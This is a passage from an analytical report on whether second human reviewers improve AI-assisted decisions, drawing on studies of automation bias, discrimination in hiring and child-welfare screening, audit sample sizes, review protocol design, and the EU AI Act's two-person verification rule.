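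Soon after the Mayfield error, the FBI also had different examiners, who did not know the original conclusions, recheck 16 earlier identifications. These were the cases in which the laboratory had searched the database with a digital image and never received the original evidence. The Inspector General reports that the examiners confirmed all 16. This is reassuring, but even if the recheck would have caught every mistake, finding none in 16 cases is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as 17 per cent. The sample also had little to do with the causes of the Mayfield error, because image quality turned out not to be one of them.

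### Habits that remain after the model has gone

Blinding hides information about the current case, so it can't undo what a reviewer has learned from earlier ones. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, participants classified images in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes, and then classified more images without it. They kept making the same kind of mistake without the AI's help, even though its errors had been noticeable and the task was easy enough for people to do well alone.

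*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings could prevent this. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in tissue samples. Most had help from a biased AI on the first 60 samples, and everyone worked alone on the last 25. The last 25 resemble blind review by an experienced user, because participants could not see the AI's output but most had already seen many of its answers.

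Some of the 175 participants in the first experiment were told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, others that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and the rest were given no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but emphasising the errors did more to stop participants from following wrong suggestions and acquiring the AI's bias. Vicente and Matute note that earlier studies by Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, so the effect may depend on the task.

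In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and biases in AI also reduced the bias that participants acquired. The third experiment added a group who received the warning but worked without AI from the start. The warning again gave some protection, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had not. Whether the AI tended to miss the disease or to diagnose it in healthy patients made no significant difference.

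The participants were learning an invented task, so they learned it partly from the AI. A radiologist or claims officer with years of experience before the model arrived may be harder to influence. But Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. New staff may be at greater risk, since they might never have done the job without the model.

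Learned habits are a particular problem if the same people take turns as first and second reviewers. Suppose the officers and panel members in Reyes's office have all spent a year reading flagged claims, and have come to treat any undeclared wage record as evidence of fraud. Two of them could judge Reyes's file separately, without seeing the flag or each other's conclusions, and make the same mistake. Blinding does not remove this dependence, because it comes from their shared experience. The office could reduce it by keeping some second reviewers away from the model altogether, or by having reviewers regularly judge claims with known answers that the model has never scored.

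## Does second review reduce discrimination between groups of people?

Suppose that the model in Reyes's benefit office flags 10 per cent of the honest claimants of one nationality and 15 per cent of the honest claimants of another. These are the model's *false positive rates*, the percentage of honest claimants in each group that it wrongly flags. A panel that reads one flagged file at a time can't work out either rate, because it never sees the honest claimants whom the model passed. Tallying the nationalities in the flagged files wouldn't reveal the rates either, since a group could appear often because the model wrongly flags a larger share of its honest claimants, because it commits more fraud or because more of its members claim.

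To find the gap, somebody has to compare many honest people from each group. With equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. For rates of 0.10 and 0.15, n is about 680. Of those 680 honest claimants in each group, the model would flag about 68 in the first and 102 in the second.

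The office needs far more data to detect a gap when the gap or the minority group is smaller. If the rates were 10 and 12.5 per cent, it would need about 2,500 honest claimants in each group. If the rates were 10 and 15 per cent but only one honest claimant in ten belonged to the second group, it would need about 4,300 in total, instead of 1,370. The office must also know which of the people it flagged were honest, which the review is supposed to find out.

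A panel can still narrow a gap between groups that it hasn't noticed. Suppose the officer upholds every flag and the panel reverses 60 per cent of the wrong fraud findings in both groups. The share of honest people wrongly found to have committed fraud falls from 10 to 4 per cent in the first group and from 15 to 6 per cent in the second. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, but honest members of the second group are still one and a half times as likely to be wrongly found to have committed fraud. If the panel reverses only 40 per cent of the wrong findings in the second group, the rates become 4 and 9 per cent. Both groups then suffer fewer errors than before the panel's review, but the gap is back to 5 points and the second group's risk is more than twice the first's.

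### Hiring advice that favours one group

When two candidates are equally good, either choice is defensible, so a second reviewer has no error to correct in a single decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States choices of this kind. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two equally qualified ones were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants who rejected the unsuitable candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

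Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants did not significantly favour White or non-White candidates. When a simulated AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose a White majority about 90 per cent of the time, and when it recommended only non-White candidates, they chose a non-White majority about 91 per cent of the time. Another simulated AI had a milder bias, based on tests of real language models. It favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

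Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise like those in some workplace bias training. They seemed to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

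The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters follow biased advice. The candidates were equally good, so recruiters could use the recommendation as a tiebreaker without choosing a worse candidate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants who differed in several ways (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

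The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" one left out the last two. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on the performance of one applicant they had chosen.

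Professionals followed the generic model's advice as readily as the fair model's, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. They didn't follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

This modest influence was enough to change who benefited. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce the bias by nationality. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and professionals who received its advice discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without AI, so neither model restrained people who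 wanted to favour a particular group.

Both experiments cover only the link between the model and the first reviewer. Gaudeul's team also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them, with 14 experts on fair AI and with eight policymakers. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

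Based on these discussions, Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on things that only a person can judge, reviewing the overrides for bias, and monitoring the results of all decisions. They did not test these measures. Reviewing overrides would be a form of second review, but it would miss every discriminatory recommendation that the first reviewer accepted.

Warnings may work better against ordinary errors. In a simulated selection exercise in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make errors. Telling people that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. The researchers did not measure discrimination.

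### Correcting scores without noticing the pattern

Reviewers' attitudes may determine which biased recommendations they correct. *Selective adherence* means following an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits a stereotype the reviewer already holds. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who proposed the term, found that people relied more on an algorithm's negative assessments when these concerned a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. *Michael is better than Mehmet* looked for this tendency among 260 German speakers, who reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants.

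For half of the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans on a 100-point scale. All eight applicants for a job appeared together, so participants could compare the matched pairs directly. But only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased scores said the algorithm had favoured Germans, compared with 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores.

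Participants could change the scores, and their changes reduced the bias more than those answers suggest. On average, people who saw the biased scores narrowed the gap between the Turkish applicants and their German counterparts by about six points, while people who saw the unbiased scores changed the difference by less than two. People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias, so some may have corrected individual scores without recognising a pattern. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report discrimination could therefore miss it even while they are partly correcting it.

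The evidence for selective adherence was weak. People with more negative feelings towards Turks were less likely to report the bias, but this explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. A measure of prejudice against Turkish managers was not related to noticing the bias or to the size of the corrections. Most participants also had no human resources experience. If selective adherence does affect recruiters, a second reviewer who holds the same stereotype as the first would tend to approve the same biased scores.

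### Child welfare workers who reduced an algorithm's disparities

The best evidence that human review can reduce discrimination comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where officials decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. A model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each report from 1 to 20. In the first stage of review, a caseworker gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. In the second stage, a supervisor reviews the report and the score and makes the final decision.

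*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county's decisions with those the tool would have produced if every score of 15 or more had led to an investigation. The county later sent the researchers better data, and the figures below come from their reanalysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

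| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff investigated fewer children than the tool would have, which by itself tends to shrink the percentage-point gap between Black and White children. But the ratio between their investigation rates fell too. Black children would have been 36 per cent more likely than White children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16 per cent more likely under the staff's decisions. In interviews, staff said they weighed everything they knew about a family and allowed for the tool's limitations.

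The tool has never made decisions by itself, so its row in the table depends on the threshold the researchers chose. A threshold of 15 gives the second-largest gap of those between 10 and 20, although in the original analysis staff had a smaller gap than the tool at all of these thresholds. A gap in investigations may also partly reflect a difference in need, and an investigation can protect a child as well as burden a family.

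The second reviewer's share of the credit is unknown. For the highest scores, the tool defaulted to an investigation that only a supervisor could cancel. Supervisors cancelled it for 21 per cent of these children, so they were clearly not approving every recommendation by reflex. But the overall figure doesn't show how often the caseworker had already recommended against investigating, or whether the cancellations narrowed the racial gap.

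Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dismiss the comparison with the tool alone as purely theoretical. They instead use 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to study whether adding the tool changed what staff did. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by about 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in the rate of removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent.

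This improvement is larger than the one in the table, possibly because Rittenhouse's team counted reports instead of children and had five more years of earlier data. Two of the three authors had helped to develop the tool. The effects were concentrated among the highest-scoring reports, where the default was to investigate and the model's framing may have made staff more consistent. However, supervisors reviewed recommendations both before and after the tool arrived, so the study measures the effect of adding a model to human review, not the effect of adding a second reviewer.

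The closest thing to a test with panels is a trial in a Colorado county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly determined whether teams of about five workers could see a model's score when they discussed a family. The trial covered 4,681 children, and each team had to reach a unanimous decision. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Among all children, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score were probably more accurate and fairer than the model alone would have been.

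Only about 170 of the children were Black, so the results for them are uncertain. The estimated reductions in racial and other disparities in harm were large but not statistically significant. Teams made the decisions in both arms of the trial, so the trial can't show whether a team is fairer than one person.

Two differences could explain why child welfare staff resisted the model's disparities when participants in the hiring experiments did not. The Colorado teams knew the current allegation, which the model did not use, while participants in the hiring experiments had little or no information beyond what the model supposedly used. Staff in both counties also considered the report before they looked at the score, whereas Wilson's participants saw the recommendations together with the résumés.

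Extra information does not guarantee fairer decisions, though. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail judges, who also had more information about a case than a risk score used. The judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations more often for some kinds of defendants than for others. As a result, racial disparities were larger than under either the algorithm's recommendations alone or the judges' decisions before they had the algorithm.

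### Comparing three remedies

An organisation that suspects discrimination could add a second reviewer to each case, choose a more diverse panel or carry out a *statistical audit*, which compares decisions about different groups across many cases.

| Remedy | Can detect | Likely to miss | Tested as a second stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer for each case | A decision that the evidence contradicts, or a reason that openly refers to a person's group | A gap in error rates, or a pattern of choices between equals | In use in Allegheny County, but with no estimate of its separate effect |
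| More diverse panel | The same, plus assumptions that some members don't share | A gap in error rates, or a bias common to all members | Only in groups that made the first decision |
| Statistical audit | A gap in outcomes or error rates | Which individual decisions were wrong | Only as an analysis of past decisions |

A diverse panel can offset biases that differ between its members, but averaging their opinions does not remove a bias they share. There is little evidence that groups are fairer than individuals. Groups in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues had a smaller racial gap in accuracy than individuals, but this may have been due to chance. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in fairness when bigger teams used the model, but they did not assign workers to teams at random, and bigger teams are not necessarily more diverse.

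Of the three, only an audit can reliably find a gap like the one between 10 and 15 per cent. It can also lead to action, as when the DWP decided to retrain its model for benefit advances.

Audits can be wrong, though. When Stapleton and colleagues repeated their analysis with the county's better data, the number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697. In the first analysis, the tool alone had been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. In the second, it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers could not say which was better. The investigation rate had also appeared to rise by about 10 points after the tool was introduced, but that rise disappeared in the second analysis. The racial gap hardly changed, which is a good reason to trust that finding more than the others.

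An organisation could also show the results of an audit to the people who judge individual cases. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who made simulated parole decisions. Participants worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and White candidates was 27 percentage points without the AI, 17 with its recommendations and 11 with the chart as well.

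Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendations and 32 with the chart. The researchers counted a gap in either direction as bias, so chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who was right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. These figures suggest that chance could account for all of this apparently large improvement, although the researchers report a simulation in which the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. They had also generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations by race, so the AI had no real bias for participants to correct.

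## How should a two-stage review be designed and tested?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete two-stage review against its alternatives, so an organisation has to assemble one from parts with uneven evidence behind them. In Dana Reyes's benefit office, a reasonable protocol would run in this order:

1. The officer reads the claim and records a judgement before seeing the model's score. Some unflagged claims go into the same pile, so that receiving a file does not reveal a flag.
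2. A second reviewer judges the file without seeing the score or the officer's finding.
3. If the two disagree, they open both judgements and argue from the documents. They see the model's score only after giving their reasons, and it never breaks a tie.
4. Both reviewers log their reasons, whether or not they agree with the model.
5. The office mixes in claims with known answers, some of them containing planted errors, and counts how many each person catches.

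The staff time required depends on how long a case takes to read. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes per case reviewing default judgments, which courts give against defendants who never responded. At that speed, one reviewer would need about 67 hours to read 1,000 claims. The table shows how much time each step would add if both reviewers read every claim.

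| Step | Evidence | Extra work | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the model's answer | Tested, with mixed results | Almost none | None |
| Blind second judgement | Tested between human readers, but not after a first reviewer who uses a model | 67 hours | Wait for a second reviewer |
| Argue disagreements from the evidence | Inferred | 28 hours | Wait for a meeting |
| Log reasons | Inferred | 33 hours | None |
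| Plant known errors | Tested in experiments, untested as a routine measure | 3 hours, plus preparation | None |

These figures assume the error rates from the earlier example, in which two independent reviewers disagree on about 83 claims. They also assume that logging takes a minute per reading, that the office plants 20 errors, and that settling a disagreement takes as long as five readings, as in breast screening. Under these assumptions, the protocol nearly triples the work, from 67 hours to about 197. Delay matters less to Reyes, whose payments continue until the review ends, than to a woman waiting for a mammogram result. But each week of delay in a real fraud case costs the office about £140.

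In Agudo's experiments, most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once the AI's verdict became the default. The office should therefore make the officer's own judgement the default and save it even if the officer later changes it. Comparing the saved judgement with the final decision shows which decisions the officer changed after seeing the model's recommendation.

The log can also help reviewers think beyond the model's framing. In the court experiment, reviewers recorded a separate decision on each legal requirement, with a confidence score from 0 to 100. In a benefit log, reviewers could similarly answer separately whether somebody earned the wages, whether that person was Reyes and whether Reyes declared them. The second question was missing from Reyes's file. Reviewers should have to answer all the questions whichever way they decide, because Beck's crowdworkers let more errors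 through when rejecting a figure took extra work but accepting it did not.

### Planting errors

A supervisor could imitate Reyes's case by attaching a stranger's payroll record to the file of a claimant known to be honest, flagging the claim and seeing who notices the mistake. The supervisor would have to withdraw the file before anyone stopped a payment.

Asking experts to re-examine finished cases would be simpler, but they may not agree on what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI, ten annotators rated the same 50 supposed errors. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.28 for whether each decision contained an error and 0.04 for whether the error was unacceptable. With agreement this low, a reviewer's catch rate would depend heavily on which experts judged the cases.

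A few planted errors are not enough to estimate one officer's catch rate precisely. If an officer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 40 to 80 per cent. Distinguishing an officer who catches 60 per cent from one who catches 80 per cent takes about 78 planted errors for each officer, by the formula used earlier for false positive rates. An officer who reads 100 claims a day, two of them with planted errors, would need about two months to see that many. The office also needs claims with correct recommendations to measure wrongful overturns.

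If both reviewers judge the same planted errors, the office can measure dependence as well. Suppose each misses 40 out of 100 and they miss 25 in common. The second reviewer has then missed 62.5 per cent of the first reviewer's misses, and the formula applied earlier to fingerprint examiners gives a dependence of

(0.625 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.38

Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. Beck's participants caught most simple slips but missed most accounting errors, so an office that planted only slips would overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Planting too many errors could also keep reviewers unusually alert, and the FBI found that preparing good ones takes time. The results can also be used to give reviewers individual feedback, and people in the monitoring experiments tried harder when they expected it.

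### Which claims should get a second review?

Reading every claim twice adds more work than any other part of the protocol. To compare the alternatives, suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. The officer accepts 40 of those mistakes and wrongly overturns 18 correct recommendations, making 58 errors. Suppose also that the model's 200 least certain recommendations contain 60 of its mistakes, and that the officer is equally reliable on certain and uncertain recommendations.

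| Claims sent to the second reviewer | Readings | Officer's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000 | 58 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 6 |
| Only those where the officer and the model disagree | 78 | 18 |
| Only those where the model is uncertain | 200 | 27 |
| Disagreements, uncertain claims and a random tenth of the rest | 315 | 44 |

Reviewing only disagreements is efficient, because nearly a quarter of those claims contain an error. But all 18 of those errors are correct recommendations that the officer overturned. The second reviewer never sees the 40 model mistakes that the officer accepted, because the officer and the model agree on those claims. The problem gets worse as the officer checks less carefully. An officer who approved every recommendation unread would produce no disagreements, and all 100 of the model's mistakes would stand.

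Using the officer's saved first judgement to identify disagreements would help a little. It would pick up claims that the officer judged correctly at first before deferring to the model, but it would miss any claim where the officer's first judgement and the model's recommendation were both wrong.

Reviewing uncertain claims works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. The study tested one way of routing cases by a model's scores, but it did not validate those scores as measures of confidence or observe any reviewers. In Reyes's case, the name and date of birth both matched, so the model would probably have been confident.

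A random sample corrects few errors, but it is the only one of the three narrower routes that can estimate how often the officer and a confident model are both wrong about the same claim. The clinical audit in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* likewise sends a random 10 per cent of its remaining items to senior reviewers. In the benefit office, the sampled tenth would contain only one or two such errors per 1,000 claims, so the office would have to combine results from many months.

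The combined route sends less than a third of claims for a second reading, but these include three-quarters of the errors. It cuts the protocol's extra work by about half. It also makes the break-even condition easier to meet, because correct judgements outnumber wrong ones by only about 6 to 1 among the selected claims, compared with 16 to 1 across all claims.

### When automation beats adding a person

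An organisation could also let the model decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026). Online participants in the United States judged whether statements were true, earning 35 cents for each correct answer, and could search the web. The language model GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 per cent of statements rated 0.7 were true.

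In the first experiment, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability, x, for every statement. The researchers measured how often people were right at each value of x and called this V(x). If the AI decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Handing the decision to a person therefore raises accuracy only if

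V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI's probability was 0.5, people were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. But when the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better to copy the AI. A second experiment with 2,000 people tested several policies.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People with AI advice | 72.3% |
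| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people without advice otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people with advice otherwise | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident was more accurate than letting people make every final decision, and it cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Human overconfidence was the main reason for the difference in accuracy. In the first experiment, 29 per cent of the statements that people called definitely false were true. People gave the AI's probability roughly the weight it deserved but trusted their own research too much, so they overturned too many correct answers.

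Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that combining the AI's probability with people's own assessments could achieve at most 75.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.9 per cent from automating the cases where the AI was confident. This suggests that asking for a person's judgement first would add little accuracy where automation is possible. However, they calculated this limit rather than testing it, and they used assessments that people had made after seeing the AI's probability.

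People can add less when the model is better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the researchers estimate 86.4 per cent accuracy for the AI alone, 83.0 per cent if people decided every case with its advice and 86.7 per cent under the best policy. That policy would still send people 13.9 per cent of the statements, for a gain of 0.3 of a percentage point over the AI alone. The estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol may also be more accurate than estimated, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key. An office that plants errors should therefore check its own answer key carefully.

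These results seriously challenge the idea that every decision needs a human reviewer, let alone two, but they don't settle the matter for a benefit office. The participants were amateurs, and in earlier work by Agarwal and others, radiologists erred by giving the AI too little weight instead of overrating themselves. The policy also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas wrongly stopping Reyes's rent money may be much worse than overpaying someone for a month. Because nobody reviews the confident cases, Sol would misclassify about 7 to 9 of every 100 statements without any person seeing them, based on the published figures and assuming the answer key is right. An office that automated confident flags would need to audit a random sample of them and use the statistical audits described earlier to find out whether the errors fell on one group.

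### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will restrict how organisations use remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, for example to unlock a device, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains.

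The rule has broad exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained, as happened to Brandon Mayfield.

The rule is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it and the other requirements for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing compliance. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already on the market or in service by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

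"Separately" suggests that each person must make a comparison, so a supervisor who merely countersigns should not count. But the article does not require blind review, so one person may see the other's verdict. *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that both people may work for the same organisation, that one may be the person operating the system, and that automatic records of the two verifications could be sufficient. The rule can't ensure that the two people's errors are independent, because one may know the other's verdict and both start from the candidate that the software picked.

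The system's logs must identify the people who verified its results, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 12.3(d)*. Such a log can show that two people pressed "confirm", but not that the second person looked at the result. If the rule had applied to the FBI's fingerprint search, the two examiners who matched Mayfield's print would probably have satisfied it.

Because both people must confirm a match, the rule is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. It can reduce false matches but not missed ones, since nobody has to verify a search that returns no match. An organisation that wants to exceed the legal minimum could have the second person compare the images blind, though this would add some administration.

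### Does requiring oversight legitimise bad systems?

Such rules may do harm if the people they rely on can't do the job. Green (2021) argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight that policies on government algorithms expect of them. Giving reviewers more discretion, or requiring their oversight to be "meaningful", does not solve the problem. Green told the *Financial Times* that one practical reason is that overseers have many cases and "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, 2025).

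The policy then does harm because a reviewer's presence gives the public and the agency a false sense of security, which lets the agency adopt a flawed algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability because a person made the final decision. A second reviewer could make this worse in Reyes's office. Officials could defend the payroll matching by pointing to two layers of review, even though neither reviewer can see the database that caused the error.

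Green proposes shifting the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight fails because organisations arrange it badly. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, and conclude that training and procedures can embed automation bias or reduce it. They accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but think well-adjusted technical and human safeguards offer the best chance of managing the risks. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County, whose decisions showed a smaller racial gap than their tool alone would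 have produced, are further evidence against dismissing human review. Green's proposal could accommodate both points, since an agency with such evidence could present it when seeking approval.

Another reply is that some worries about government AI, such as error and bias, also accompanied earlier technologies, as Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State*. If so, an agency should compare a model and its reviewers with the process already in place, because rejecting the model leaves that process and its mistakes in place. Public approval also has limits, since citizens who approved the benefit office's model in general would not have known about two people with the same name and date of birth.

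An agency may also be unable to show that its reviewers catch errors until it has tried them out. It could first test them on old or invented cases, then run a limited trial without using the model's recommendations in real decisions. Green's demand for evidence seems right even if one doubts the public vote. Article 14(5) would be better justified if someone had shown that its two verifiers outperform one.

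### The missing experiment

The most useful test would be a randomised trial with three arms. In all three, a first reviewer judges cases with a real model's recommendation. One arm has no second reviewer. In another, a second reviewer sees the recommendation and the first reviewer's verdict, and in the last, a second reviewer sees neither. Researchers would measure catch rates, wrongful overturn rates and the gap in errors between groups.

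Researchers should assign whole teams to work with or without a second review for several months, and tell the first reviewers whether somebody will check their work. If the researchers secretly sent individual cases for a second review, they would miss whether first reviewers relax when they expect a check. Teams without a second review should get the same total staff time, perhaps as longer readings. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether adding a second person is better than giving the first one twice as long.

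The three measures need very different amounts of data. By the same formula as before:

- To distinguish a catch rate of 40 per cent under open review from 55 per cent under blind review, each arm needs about 170 planted errors.
- To distinguish wrongful overturn rates of 1 and 2 per cent, each arm needs about 2,300 correct judgements.
- To detect a fall in the gap between two groups' false positive rates from 5 percentage points to 2, as in the earlier example with rates of 10 and 15 per cent, each arm needs about 2,700 honest claimants from each group. That is more than 16,000 people across the trial.

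Assigning whole teams would increase all of these numbers, because members of a team tend to make similar decisions. A small trial could therefore answer the question about catches but provide almost no evidence about discrimination. Giving reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's nationality would reduce the number needed.

There seems to be no trial with these three arms among the preprints of 2025 and 2026, although one could have been missed or published elsewhere. Research on AI advice has mostly compared people with and without an algorithm's help. The rapid review of randomised trials in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) searched for such comparisons, and the court experiment has the same two arms. Westbrook's simulation came closer to the human part of this design but had no model, while Grimon and Mills's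 trial varied access to a model's score but not the number of reviewers. Researchers could build the missing trial by adding a model to Westbrook's design and an open second check as a third arm.
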